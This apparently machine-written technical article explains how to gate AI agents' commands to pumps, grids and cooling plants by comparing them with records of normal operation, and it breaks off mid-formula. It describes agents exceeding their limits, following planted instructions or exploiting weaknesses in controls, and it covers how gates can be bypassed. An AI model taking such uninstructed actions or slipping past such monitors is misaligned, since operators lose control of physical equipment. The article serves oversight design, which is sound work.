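# Checking AI Agents' Control Actions Against Normal Operation in Critical Infrastructure

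## What the gate is for and what "normal" means

Automatic controllers run most of the equipment in power grids, waterworks and process plants. Utilities and researchers are now adding AI agents to that work. An "agent" here is any automated controller that proposes control actions, such as a new speed for a pump or a target for the energy stored in a battery. Some agents learn by trial and error in a simulator, and others run on a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Either kind can issue a wrong command that nobody foresaw, which has physical consequences when it reaches a pump or a circuit breaker.

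One safeguard is a gate between the agent and the equipment, which compares each command with a record of normal operation and holds back those that look too unusual. Many plants already use a similar check, the anomaly detector, which monitors sensor readings for odd patterns and alerts the staff. Most measurements of how well such checks work come from those detectors and from simulated plants, and few come from gates in service.

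### The control loop and the agent's place in it

A town's hilltop reservoir shows how control works. A sensor reports that the water is 3.1 metres deep. The setpoint, the level the staff want, is 3.5 metres. A controller, usually a small industrial computer, calculates the difference and speeds up a pump. The pump is the actuator, the part that acts on the physical process. The level rises, the sensor reports again, and the loop repeats. In a control room, an operator watches many such loops and changes setpoints in response to demand, weather or the price of electricity.

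An agent can take over the operator's role and choose setpoints, or take over the controller's role and command the pump directly. Its role affects how much time the gate has to check each action. A setpoint may change every few minutes, while the ordinary controller continues to make the fast adjustments. A direct command may have to reach the pump within a fraction of a second, including the time for the check.

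In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) and seven partner agencies published principles on AI in operational technology, the hardware and software that control physical processes. The agencies warn that AI systems may not meet the strict timing requirements of operational technology, and that this matters more when the AI takes an active part in control.

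Many agents stay outside the control loop. They show a recommendation on a screen, and a person decides. Haufe's *Vom Assistenten zum autonomen Agenten*, a German article on agents in grid operation, distinguishes assistants from agents by access rights. An assistant can only read data, while an agent can also write them. By that test, the "agent" for grid control rooms presented by the Fraunhofer institute IOSB-AST is in effect an assistant, because it has read-only access in its pilots and calls preprogrammed analysis tools. Planning software being piloted by a distribution network operator does count as an agent, because it requests missing documents unprompted and writes what it extracts into the planning data.

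The effect of an error also depends on where the agent writes the value. A wrong setpoint starts to change the flow of water or current immediately, whereas a wrong entry in a planning database has no effect until someone uses it. CISA and ASD's ACSC urge caution with AI that directly influences control because problems can escalate before operators notice them. An advisory agent can also become an acting one in effect, without any change in its access rights, if operators habitually accept its recommendations. The agencies list such overreliance among the risks.

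### What agents do in late 2026

The clearest case of real use is in planning. Duke Energy, a large US utility, uses agents from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for parts of its interconnection studies, the engineering work done before a new power station is connected to the grid. T&D World's *AWS, Duke Energy Use AI Agents to Accelerate Interconnection Studies* reports AWS's estimate that the agents cut data preparation from roughly two weeks of manual work to hours. Conventional simulation software still does the modelling, and Duke's engineers make all final decisions. Work closer to the control room is attracting public money. Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, reports that the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission funds AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time, though funding doesn't show that the tools are in use.

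Research systems, which use recorded or simulated data, go further. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) points out that a language model can write a plausible power schedule that breaks physical limits and present it as confidently as a correct one. In the proposed system, the language model interprets the request and picks the tools, a trusted solver does the arithmetic, and a "verification gate" checks the result against physical and operational constraints before an operator sees it. If the check fails, the system retries a limited number of times or reports failure.

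They tested this in four case studies, each against a language model working alone on the same data. For electric vehicle charging, the combined system matched the schedule of a standard optimisation program, and the energy that drivers requested but did not receive was lower by a factor of 7.5 to 9.5 than with the language model alone. A second system, for diagnosing grids after the loss of a component, repaired 17 of 39 cases and cut total limit violations by 52.3%. The 22 unrepaired cases are a fair reason to keep such an agent away from live switches for now. Unlike the gate discussed here, the verification gate in this work checks results against physical constraints rather than past operation, and it protects a report to an operator rather than equipment.

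CISA and ASD's ACSC similarly report that language models typically work in business networks, possibly on data exported from the plant, while simpler predictive models work nearer the machinery. Some modern controllers already run small pre-trained models for tasks such as balancing loads or maintaining a known safe state. None of these accounts describes a language model that writes setpoints to live equipment without human approval, so a gate for such an agent prepares for a use that these organisations have not reported.

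### One proposed action, from command to log

Suppose that an agent does run the pumps of the hilltop reservoir, and that a gate stands between the two. The gate needs a reference, meaning the data (or a model fitted to them) that stand for normal operation. Here the reference is a year of pump speeds together with the hour, the reservoir level and the town's demand. With invented numbers, one command passes through the gate like this:

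1. Propose. At 02:40, with the reservoir almost full and demand low, the agent issues a command to run pump 2 at 92% of full speed. The pump has not yet received it, so it is still only a proposed action.
2. Score. The gate computes a number that grows as the proposal departs from the reference. On comparable nights pump 2 ran at 40% to 65%. The score comes out at 4.1.
3. Compare. The engineers have fixed a threshold of 3.0, above which the gate flags an action.
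4. Release or hold. Since 4.1 exceeds 3.0, the gate holds the command back, and the plant does whatever its designers chose as a fallback, for instance keeping the last accepted speed.
5. Log. The gate records the proposal, the state of the plant, the score, the threshold and the outcome. An engineer can later add whether the command was in fact acceptable.

The same 92% speed at seven in the morning, when the town is awake and the reservoir is low, might score 0.8 and pass. The gate scores the action together with the circumstances because a speed is neither normal nor abnormal on its own.

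Without the log, nobody can find out how often the gate is wrong. CISA and ASD's ACSC tell operators to log the inputs and outputs of AI components and to give the AI its own identity in the logs, separate from those of ordinary users and machines.

### Unusual is not the same as unsafe

"Normal" can mean usual or acceptable, and a gate measures only whether an action is usual. The technical term for an unusual action is "out-of-distribution". Each case in the reference is a pair $(x, a)$, where $x$ is the state of the plant and $a$ is the action that someone or something took in that state. A proposed action is out-of-distribution if the process that produced those pairs would rarely produce it in the plant's current state, whether or not it would cause harm.

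Whether an action is safe depends on the plant's physics and its current state, including conditions that no sensor measures. An action can therefore be normal but unsafe, or abnormal but safe.

| | Safe in the circumstances | Unsafe in the circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | An agent refills a reservoir overnight at the customary pump speed. | An agent loads a power line to its customary evening level during a heatwave that has lowered the line's safe limit. The reference contains no air temperatures. |
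| Unusual | An agent starts every pump at 3 a.m. because firefighters are drawing heavily on the mains. | An agent shuts off the cooling water to a chemical reactor in the middle of a reaction. |

A gate of this kind can tell usual actions from unusual ones (the rows of the table), but not safe actions from unsafe ones (the columns). It works well to the extent that unsafe actions are also unusual. That is plausible for a plant whose staff have run it competently for years, but much less so for one whose staff have long had a bad habit. If operators routinely ran a pump too hard last year, the reference data includes that behavior and the gate will allow it.

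Engineers can partly fix the heatwave case by adding air temperature to the reference. A customary load on an exceptionally hot evening then becomes an unusual combination, which the gate may flag. The firefighting case is harder because emergencies are rare, so a record of normal operation contains few of the right responses to them. CISA and ASD's ACSC mention the difficulty of capturing safety-related edge cases as a general problem with industrial data. A gate is therefore prone to hold back a correct command in an emergency, when delay does the most harm. This seems to be engineering judgement rather than a measured result, but it is a strong reason to pair the gate with checks that address safety directly, such as fixed limits or a simulation of the command's effects.

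### Counting the gate's mistakes

Two rates describe how a gate performs. The false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable actions that the gate flags. The detection rate is the share of unacceptable actions that it flags. An action is acceptable if a well-informed engineer would have let it through.

Suppose an agent proposed 1,010 actions, and engineers later judged 1,000 of them acceptable and 10 unacceptable. The gate flagged 20 of the acceptable actions and 7 of the unacceptable ones, so its false-alarm rate was 20/1,000, or 2%, and its detection rate was 7/10, or 70%. If the engineers had set the threshold to give a 1% false-alarm rate, then 1% was the nominal rate and 2% was the realised rate.

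A rate of 2% sounds small, yet of the 27 flags in this example 20 were false. The reason is that acceptable actions vastly outnumber the others. With $q$ for the share of all proposals that are unacceptable, $d$ for the detection rate and $f$ for the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are justified is

$$\frac{dq}{dq + f(1-q)}.$$

In the example, 26% of the gate's flags are correct. If a better agent made one unacceptable proposal for every 1,000 acceptable ones, only about 3% of the same gate's flags would be correct. Improving the agent therefore makes each alarm less likely to be real, and operators who see thirty false alarms for each real one will probably stop looking closely.

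The workload also depends on how often the agent proposes an action. A 2% false-alarm rate means about six false alarms a day if the agent proposes one action every five minutes, and more than 170 if it proposes one every ten seconds.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but it can only lower the detection rate or leave it unchanged. The false-alarm rate is also easier to measure, because acceptable actions are plentiful. If the gate flags 20 of 1,000 acceptable actions, the 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate is 1.2% to 3.1%. If it detects seven of ten actions it should catch, the interval for the detection rate is 35% to 93%. These intervals assume independent cases, which successive actions in a plant often are not. Engineers therefore usually choose the false-alarm rate, set the threshold to match, and then run separate tests to find out what the gate catches.

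### What official guidance asks of operators

CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend most parts of a gate, though they don't use the term. They want operators to limit active AI control of equipment without a human in the loop, and write that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in these plants. For AI agents, they suggest error-checking that keeps outputs "within the expected bounds". When an AI system changes control logic, a person should step in at points set by safety thresholds or readings from alternative sensors. Every AI-enabled process should have a failsafe that returns it to conventional automation or manual control.

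A fixed maximum pump speed would satisfy the wording about bounds. But the agencies also expect that software thresholds can shift from setpoints to anomaly detection as an operator's procedures mature, which is close to the gate described above. Their worked example applies statistical process control, a long-established method for spotting outliers in a series of measurements, to the output of a model that predicts when equipment will need maintenance. That model has read-only access, so the check catches strange recommendations.

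The agencies give sensible advice on error rates but no figure. They tell operators to know what false positives and false negatives to expect, and to compare the false positives with the base rate of true ones, as in the formula above. They warn that erroneous alarms distract operators and can cause needless downtime. In a fictional assessment of AI for generator maintenance, they cap network bandwidth use at 80% and aim to cut downtime by 25%, but they require only that erroneous alarms be "rare" and that alarms come with enough context for someone to act on them.

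The later document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA. It sets out ten voluntary practices for a different audience, mainly organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though the practices "may also apply to deployers". "Super intelligence" in the title is a substitute for "artificial intelligence", not a claim about capability. As ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains, a recent executive order directs federal agencies to use the new term in official communications.

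The practices concern the "control incident", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. One of their examples is unauthorised manipulation of physical actuators. The definition excludes actions that result from an attacker's planted instructions, since someone did instruct them. A gate cannot make that distinction, because it gives a pump command the same score whether the agent erred, followed an attacker or exceeded its task unprompted. Investigators have to establish the cause afterwards. The agencies also define a near-miss, an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one. Some commands that a gate holds back would presumably qualify.

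Several of the practices transfer easily to a plant. NIST, NSA and CISA call for mechanisms that rapidly block or terminate an agent's activity, and for controls designed with the expectation that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a lawyers' summary of all ten practices, adds preserving rejected actions as evidence and replaying an incident to verify that strengthened controls would have caught it. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, a shutdown policy should also cover what happens if the monitor itself fails through an outage or tampering. For a gate, that means deciding in advance whether commands pass or stop when the gate is down.

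All this is in some tension with the earlier emphasis on human oversight. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes a NIST workshop on AI incidents where participants warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react. An automatic hold can give the operator time, if the process tolerates the wait.

The lawyers in National Law Review expect the voluntary practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company designed and deployed its AI reasonably. The NIST document's practices on technical controls give no numerical rate for false alarms, and the lawyers' summary of all ten practices mentions none, so for now a utility that installs a gate has to choose its own rate and be ready to justify it.

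## Choosing what to check and recording normal operation

Before a utility chooses its own false-alarm rate, it has to decide what the gate will compare with past operation and which part of that past operation counts as normal. If either choice is poor, setting the threshold carefully won't correct it.

### Three things a gate can compare

A gate can score the action alone, rating a pump speed by how rarely it occurs in the reference, whatever the plant was doing at the time. Such a gate needs no sensor readings, so a broken sensor can't affect its score, and it catches slips such as a misplaced decimal point. But it would release the 92% speed at 02:40 from the earlier example, because pump 2 often runs that fast in the morning.

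The gate in that example scored the action given the plant's state. In symbols, it estimates $p(a \mid x)$, the probability of action $a$ among recorded cases with a state like $x$. Estimating the probability of the whole combination is a different matter, because

$$p(x,a) = p(x)\,p(a \mid x).$$

In a rare state $p(x)$ is small, so the product $p(x)\,p(a \mid x)$ is small whatever the agent proposes. A gate that uses this product tends to flag every command during a large fire, including a command to change nothing. A gate that uses only $p(a \mid x)$ avoids this in principle, but there are still few recorded emergencies to learn from. Engineers can at least have the gate report the two factors separately, so that the operator knows whether the situation or the command is unfamiliar.

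The remaining option is to check the action's predicted result. A model of the plant forecasts how the action would change levels, pressures or flows, and the gate checks the forecast against the record of normal operation, limits, or both.

Four invented commands for the hilltop reservoir show how the choices differ. The table adds a fixed limit of 100% speed for comparison.

| Proposed command for pump 2 | Fixed limit | Speed alone | Speed given the state | Predicted result |
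|---|---|---|---|---|
| 920% speed, after a decimal slip | Flags | Flags | Flags | Flags |
| 92% at 02:40, reservoir almost full | Releases | Releases | Flags | Flags (overflow) |
| 55% at 02:40, an hour after a crew shut the outlet valve | Releases | Releases | Releases, if the reference has no valve positions | Flags, if the model has the valve position |
| 50% at 07:00 with a full reservoir, where past operators always ran 90% | Releases | Releases | Flags | Releases |

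The command in the last row is sound because the agent filled the reservoir overnight and doesn't need to hurry. A gate that scores speed given the state still flags it, because nobody worked that way before. Utilities buy agents partly to find such improvements, so this mistake will probably annoy them most. Checking the predicted result avoids it, but requires a model that is right about the valve.

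### Fixed limits and simulated consequences

Fixed limits define what the plant must never do, and a simulation shows whether a command would make it do that. Neither compares the command with normal operation, so both will allow an unusual command that breaks no written rule. This is the main argument for adding a normality check to them.

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) compared five ways of checking a language model's commands on a simulated chemical plant. The first released any command the plant could execute. The second had another language model judge the command. The third simulated the command in a digital twin, a model kept in step with the plant. The last two applied fixed rules about evidence, authority and operating limits, and one of them also used a forecast of the consequences. The study ran four language models through 20 fault scenarios, 18 of which would stop the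 plant if no agent intervened.

With three of the models, the checked versions cut the stops to between five and eight. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, had 13 stops without a check, seven with the fixed rules and 15 with the language-model judge. The difference between 13 and 15 is too small to support a conclusion, but it gives no reason to use one language model to check another's commands. In four scenarios, all involving lost condenser cooling, the researchers found no single command that would have prevented a stop, so no check could have done well in them. The twin was an exact copy of the simulated plant, so the test overstates how well a twin would work at a real plant.

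None of the five methods compared a command with normal operation. Such a check would probably have worked poorly, as in the firefighting case, because normal operation rarely requires a standby pump or a cut in production. It seems better suited to routine operation, when an agent issues most of its commands, with more reliance on limits or simulation once a fault has begun.

### TwinGridShield

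*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) gives a worked example of checking the consequences of language-model agents' actions on a power grid. The agent has no credentials for the equipment. It can only submit one of four commands with defined fields: change a generator's output, open a branch (a line or transformer), disconnect a fraction of the load at one point, or do nothing. A first check rejects commands with missing fields, unknown equipment or out-of-range numbers.

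The second check applies the command to a copy of the grid's current state and solves a DC power flow. Despite its name, this is a simplified calculation for alternating-current grids, which leaves out voltage limits and reactive power:

$$p = A^{\mathsf T} B A\,\theta, \qquad f = B A\,\theta.$$

Here $p$ is the net power entering the grid at each bus (a junction), and the matrix $A$ records which buses each branch connects. $B$ holds the branches' susceptances, which determine how much power flows for a given difference in voltage angle. The program solves the left-hand equation for the angles $\theta$ and obtains the branch flows $f$ from the other. It then checks that the network is still in one piece, that no branch exceeds its rating, that generators stay within their ranges, and that disconnected load stays within set budgets. With $S$ for the set of grid states that pass these checks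 and $\hat f(x,a)$ for the predicted state, the release rule is

$$G(x,a) = \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is well formed}] \cdot \mathbb{1}[\hat f(x,a) \in S].$$

A command goes through only if $G = 1$. Otherwise the grid stays as it was, and a human operator or a separately certified controller receives the list of conditions that were not met.

Rafy proves that no released command takes the grid outside $S$, provided that every request passes through the gate, the equipment acts only on released commands, and the model predicts the relevant quantities exactly. A vendor's remote-access connection or a forgotten engineering account would give commands a way around the gate. Any gate, including one that checks commands against normal operation, depends on there being no such path, and a utility has to ensure this by securing its networks and accounts.

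The test used a standard 14-bus grid with five generators and 20 branches. It simulated the agent with a random process instead of a language model. The process was set to choose an unsafe action 84% of the time when "attacked" and 6% of the time otherwise. In 500 attacked trials, it made 421 unsafe proposals. A check of the format alone released all 421, and a filter that looked for suspicious wording in the agent's instructions released 210. TwinGridShield released none and blocked no safe commands. It took at most 0.44 milliseconds in 95% of cases.

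The zero is limited evidence, as Rafy acknowledges, because the same model decided both which actions were unsafe and which to block. It confirms that the program follows its own rules. A separate test that made the gate's model wrong is more informative. The table gives the share of unsafe actions that TwinGridShield released in that test.

| Size of the error | Load readings wrong by up to this much | Actual branch ratings lower than modelled by this much |
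|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

Errors in the load readings partly cancel because some are too high and others too low, whereas optimistic ratings are all too high. At the 20% level the detection rate falls to about 70%, and nothing in the gate's output shows the drop. The earlier example of a power line in a heatwave involves the same error if the model doesn't lower the line's rating for the heat. A simulation can therefore miss the same problem as a record that lacks air temperatures.

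A utility could guard against such errors by checking flows against 80% of the modelled ratings, but this would block more safe commands when the ratings are right. It could also compare predicted flows with past flows, to identify commands that would load a line far beyond anything in the record even if the rating permits it. Rafy did not test the rating check and this comparison together. His study also leaves out sequences of several commands, out-of-date maps of the network and failures that spread from one line to the next.

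### The data-centre cooling controller and what followed

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes an older system that did run real equipment, the controller that DeepMind and Google built to cool Google's data centres. Every five minutes, it took readings from thousands of sensors and predicted how possible actions would affect energy use and temperature. It discarded low-confidence actions, checked the rest against limits written by the operators, and sent the best one to the site. The local control system then checked that action against its own limits. Operators could switch the AI off at any time and return to conventional rules.

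From 2016, Google's system only made recommendations for operators to carry out. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) put the cooling energy savings at that stage at around 40%. The operators found carrying out the recommendations too laborious and wanted the same savings without the manual work. Under direct control, the savings grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. Gamble and Gao say they gave up some savings for safety by confining the system to a narrower operating range.

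Dropping low-confidence actions resembles a normality check, since a model's confidence is usually lowest where it has seen little data. But the agent rates its own confidence, and an agent that is wrong about the plant can be highly confident in a bad action. A separate gate with its own reference is more likely to catch such an action.

In the successor, tested on two commercial cooling plants, confidence has an explicit definition. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, trained several neural networks on the same data and used their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. With $\mu$ for the average prediction of a quantity such as a water temperature, $\sigma$ for the disagreement, $\alpha$ for a chosen weight and $u$ for the upper limit, the agent considered an action only if

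$$\mu + \alpha\sigma \le u.$$

An uncertain prediction therefore had to be further below the limit. In three-month live tests at the two sites, the agent used 9% and 13% less energy than the existing controllers.

The team had trouble setting the fixed limits. Facility managers could easily say whether a given situation was acceptable, but they had never had to write down every rule in advance. The final list had 59 limits on actions and 24 on sensor readings. Sometimes the limits contradicted each other and left the agent with no permitted action. At other times the existing controller was doing things that the agent's limits forbade, so the team had to relax those limits. A record of normal operation might have exposed some of these conflicts earlier, because past actions that break a proposed limit are easy to find.

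The predictions also had to cover a long enough period. A change in water flow takes effect within about five minutes, but chillers must not switch on and off more than once every two hours, so the agent would have had to predict whether the remaining chillers could meet demand for that long. The team used hand-written rules to set how many chillers ran and let the model decide the rest over a 15-minute horizon. A gate that forecasts results has the same problem, because a command can look harmless over 15 minutes and still cause a shortage hours later.

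Evidence from real deployments has grown slowly since then. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats the 2022 work as two field experiments rather than a lasting deployment. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployment, and that performance in the field has degraded as conditions changed. Newer designs rely more on simulation. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026), for example, proposes testing control policies in a digital twin before deployment and replacing an unsafe action with the nearest safe one.

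### A record that covers how the plant runs

Checking against past operation requires a suitable record of it. In *Accurate and fast anomaly detection in industrial processes and IoT environments*, Tonini, Vandin and colleagues (2024) formally assume that the reference data represent how much the process varies under normal conditions. They studied a machine that makes tissue paper. They had 217 measurements per second for about 19 hours, all from intervals that experts had judged free of anomalies, and they narrowed the data to one product and 119 variables.

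Nineteen hours at one reading per second produces about 68,000 rows, but they cover less than one day and a single product. Tonini and colleagues expect the assumption to hold for a long enough record, but length helps only if the plant passes through its various conditions during the recording. For a gate, it is more useful to count how many separate times each operating regime (a recurring condition such as night demand, start-up or one pump out of service) occurs in the data. A three-hour start-up produces 10,800 rows at one reading per second but counts as one occurrence.

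Seasons matter for the same reason. Some of the cooling plants that Luo and colleagues discuss run their chillers' compressors in one mode and use cold outside air for cooling in the other. The two modes have different actions and limits. A reference recorded in summer would include little or no operation in the second mode, so the gate would probably flag the plant's normal behaviour when the weather turned cold.

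The record should also be kept with a maintenance log. In the same study, chillers lost efficiency over months as dirt and scale built up, then regained it as soon as they were cleaned. Temperature readings jumped when technicians recalibrated a sensor. Without the log, such a jump looks like a fault or like data from two different plants.

Real faults have to be removed from the recorded data. Luo and colleagues found missing values, physically impossible readings, sudden jumps, sensors stuck on one number and sensors whose units didn't match those in the limits. They recalculated some values from other measurements and dropped what they could not repair. Reusing the checklist from the first site made this work much quicker at the second. Similar faults appeared in the live data, so the gate needs matching rules for the readings it receives during operation. Deliberately corrupted readings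 are a separate problem to address in testing.

When cleaning the data, engineers should keep a record if the equipment and sensors worked and the action was acceptable, even if the record looks odd. If they delete records of storms, burst mains and nights when two pumps were out, the gate will raise false alarms in those conditions. Records that fail the test should go into a labelled archive, because they are scarce and will be useful for testing the gate. CISA and ASD's ACSC caution that attackers can use large amounts of operational data kept in one place to plan more precisely targeted damage.

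### Separate data for fitting, calibration and testing

Engineers split the cleaned record into three parts. They fit the model of normal operation to the first, use the model's scores on the second (the calibration set) to set the threshold, and measure the actual false-alarm rate on the third. If they use the same data for fitting and calibration, the scores are lower than they would be for new normal data, because the model has already adapted to the data it is scoring. The threshold is then too low, and the gate raises more false alarms in service than intended.

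Splitting the rows at random doesn't solve this. If the record has one row every five minutes, the reservoir at 02:40 looks almost exactly as it did at 02:35, so a random split puts near-copies into different parts. Splitting the record into whole blocks of days works better, with gaps between them long enough for most effects of the plant's earlier state to fade. A large reservoir may need a gap of a day or more. In their live tests, Luo and colleagues alternated daily between the agent and the existing controller, and excluded the two hours after each handover from the analysis for a similar reason.

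Dividing a year into consecutive stretches for fitting, calibration and testing can tie the threshold to one season. If the calibration data come from September and October, for example, the threshold reflects neither summer demand nor frost. One remedy is to repeat a short cycle, such as 30 days with 15 for fitting, six for calibration and six for testing, and one unused day after each block. Twelve cycles give 72 calibration days spread over the year, or 20,736 cases at five-minute intervals. The cycle lasts 30 days because a 28-day cycle would put the unused days on the same weekdays every time.

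Those 20,736 cases contain only 72 nights, all from the year the engineers recorded. A test on interleaved blocks estimates how the gate would perform if that year happened again. To find out how it performs after later changes, engineers also need data from after the last fitting block, ideally several months of it.

### Why past operators are a poor yardstick for an agent

The reference described so far records what people or conventional controllers did. An agent that works differently, and perhaps better, will look abnormal in comparison. The data-centre controller learned to use winter weather to make colder water than normal, which surprised its operators and saved energy. Its successor sometimes used more power in the cooling towers so that the chillers would need less. A gate calibrated on past operators' actions could well have held back both improvements.

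The problem is worst where past practice hardly varied. Suppose operators always ran a pump at close to 60% speed at night, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. A proposal to run it at 65% would then be ten standard deviations from the mean, even though the pump would run just as safely at that speed.

Consistent operating habits also make it harder for models to learn the effects of actions. In the cooling project, the existing controller followed fixed rules and many of its settings never changed, so the neural networks learned to predict energy use from the weather and the load without using the actions. Their accuracy still looked fine by the usual measures. The team discovered the problem by changing one setting at a time and comparing the prediction with what engineers knew, for example that two chillers use more energy than one at low load. A gate built on such a model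 would predict the same result for every command and release almost all of them.

Better selection of inputs helped, but some relationships were still missing. The team then trained the agent only on data from periods when it was in control, although there was about ten times as much data from the old controller. The same reasoning applies to a gate, for which a smaller record of the right behaviour can be more useful than a large record of another controller's behaviour.

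### A trial period with proposals that nobody executes

A utility can collect such a record before it hands over control. During a trial period, the agent receives live readings and proposes actions without carrying them out, while the existing controller keeps running the plant. *LC-Opt* (2025), on liquid cooling in data centres, describes plans for such a trial, called "shadow mode", followed by supervised control of a non-critical part of the site. After the trial, engineers review the agent's own proposals and use the acceptable ones as the reference.

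An agent that makes one proposal every five minutes produces 8,640 in 30 days, and reviewing them all at a minute each takes 144 hours. Reviewing a random tenth takes about 14 hours. Engineers should also review the strangest proposals, but only the acceptable cases from the random sample belong in the calibration set. Adding the hand-picked proposals would give the set a far larger share of strange actions than the agent produces, which would make the threshold too high.

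The agent's proposals have no effect during a trial, so the plant stays in the states that the old controller produces, however many proposals are reviewed. Suppose the agent would let the reservoir run down in the evening and refill it at night on cheap electricity. The old controller keeps the reservoir full throughout the trial, so the agent never has to act on a half-empty reservoir at 22:00. After the handover, it has to do so every evening, and the reference contains no examples of that situation. Because its proposals aren't carried out during the trial, the agent may also repeat the same one every five minutes, which fills the log with near-copies.

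Reviewers judge a command without seeing what it would have done, and their habits can also affect their judgment, since a method they have never used may seem wrong to them. Simulating the disputed proposals could help, as long as the model accounts for the effects of actions.

The missing states can be recorded only once the agent starts to act, so it makes sense to keep collecting records during a stage of supervised control. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026) describes a system for grid control rooms that requires a single-use human approval before any action with side effects and logs both the approval and the execution. As a by-product, this design would produce suitable records, each containing a command, a person's judgement and what happened next. A substantially changed agent needs a new trial because its proposals no longer come from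 the process that engineers reviewed.

### What fourteen days leave out

How long a recording needs to be depends on what the plant does during that time. In *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, Le and Stadler (2026) trained an agent to defend an industrial network against intruders. They used 14 days of traffic from a software imitation of such a network, with three supervisory computers and two water tanks. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* that the agent receives six packet counts per interval and infers from them how far an attacker has got. It can then do nothing, reset a computer or a tank process, or reset everything at once. A reset can briefly interrupt operations.

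The 14 days consisted of 40,000 periods of 30 seconds. Le and Stadler wanted to know how the traffic depends on the full state of the network and the defender's latest action, which together have 52,500 combinations. Collecting about 2,000 observations of each combination would have taken roughly 100 million periods, or about 95 years. They instead estimated how traffic depends on the attacker's action alone, so their simplified model can't represent how the same attack looks in different states of the plant or how the defender's resets change the traffic.

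On the imitation network, the best version still performed nearly as well as an agent with full knowledge of the situation. But it relied on an assumed model of the attacker's behavior, which can't be derived from the packet counts. Le and Stadler did not test the agent on other configurations or other kinds of attack, and they left operational safety for later.

Software generated the normal background traffic, drawing the irregular part from random processes, and the researchers describe no seasons, maintenance shutdowns or change of staff at night. Recording for more days would therefore not have made the data much more like a real plant's. Attacks also ran during the recording, so it would need further sorting before a gate could use it as a clean reference.

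Fourteen days of data from a real waterworks would include two weekends but would miss most rare events. If an event occurs at random once a month on average, a 14-day record has a 63% chance of missing it. For an event that occurs once a year on average, the chance is 96%, and even a full year of data has a 37% chance of missing it. Engineers can list rare events by checking maintenance logs and asking staff, then decide for each whether to find older data, simulate it, or accept that the gate will flag whatever the agent does during the event.

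The agent's resets are hard to check, however long the record of normal operation is. A healthy plant hardly ever resets its control computers during operation, so a gate fitted to normal operation would flag every reset, including justified ones. Staff would have to stage resets on a test installation and record them there. Le and Stadler plan to continue their work on an industrial testbed and add safety constraints there.

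## Scoring how unusual a proposed action is

Once engineers have a clean reference, they need a formula for the score. Some formulas need only averages and correlations, while others need a trained neural network or a physical model of the plant. Most of the tests described here measured how well a score detects faults in plant data, and only a few measured how well it detects bad proposals from an agent.

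### Two variables at a pumping station

At a hypothetical pumping station, operators run the pump faster when the town draws more water. In the reference, demand and pump speed have a correlation of 0.8. One night, demand is 1.5 standard deviations below its average, and the agent proposes a speed 1.6 standard deviations above its average. Neither value is remarkable on its own. If both variables follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), about 13% of demands and 11% of speeds are at least that far from the average. But running the pump fast when demand is low contradicts the usual pattern.

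The Mahalanobis distance picks up such contradictions. Let $z$ be the list of values that describe the plant's state and the proposed action, and $\mu$ the average of $z$ in the reference. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records how much each variable varies and how each pair varies together. The squared distance is

$$D^2 = (z-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu).$$

Because of the inverse matrix, a departure counts for more in directions where the reference data hardly vary. Process engineers know this score as Hotelling's $T^2$. With demand $d$ and speed $a$ in standard deviations and their correlation $\rho$, it becomes

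$$D^2 = \frac{d^2 - 2\rho\,d\,a + a^2}{1-\rho^2} = \frac{2.25 + 3.84 + 2.56}{0.36} = 24.0.$$

For two normally distributed variables, 99% of normal cases score below 9.21, so the gate flags the proposal.

The same number splits into two parts:

$$D^2 = d^2 + \frac{(a-\rho d)^2}{1-\rho^2}.$$

The first part depends only on the state, and the second measures how far the action is from the usual one in that state. At this demand the usual speed is $0.8 \times (-1.5) = -1.2$, so the proposed speed is 2.8 above it. The first part is 2.25 and the second is 21.8. For normally distributed data, this is the earlier split of $p(x,a)$ into $p(x)$ and $p(a \mid x)$, written in logarithms.

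Now suppose that demand falls to 3.5 standard deviations below average on a public holiday, and the agent proposes a speed 2.8 standard deviations below average. That is the usual speed for such a demand, so the action part is zero. The joint score is 12.25, all of it from the state, and any other speed would score even higher. A gate that uses the joint score would therefore flag every possible command, as in the earlier case of the large fire.

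So a gate should compare the action part with its own limit, which is 6.63 for one normally distributed variable at the 99% level. The state part is still useful as a warning. At such low demand, the "usual" speed is extrapolated along a straight line beyond most of the data, so the action part's zero is less reliable than it would be on an ordinary night.

With several state variables $x$ and several actions $a$, the usual action comes from a linear regression of the actions on the state. In the formulas below, subscripts mark the blocks of $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ that belong to each:

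$$\hat a(x) = \mu_a + \Sigma_{ax}\Sigma_{xx}^{-1}(x-\mu_x), \qquad S = \Sigma_{aa} - \Sigma_{ax}\Sigma_{xx}^{-1}\Sigma_{xa},$$

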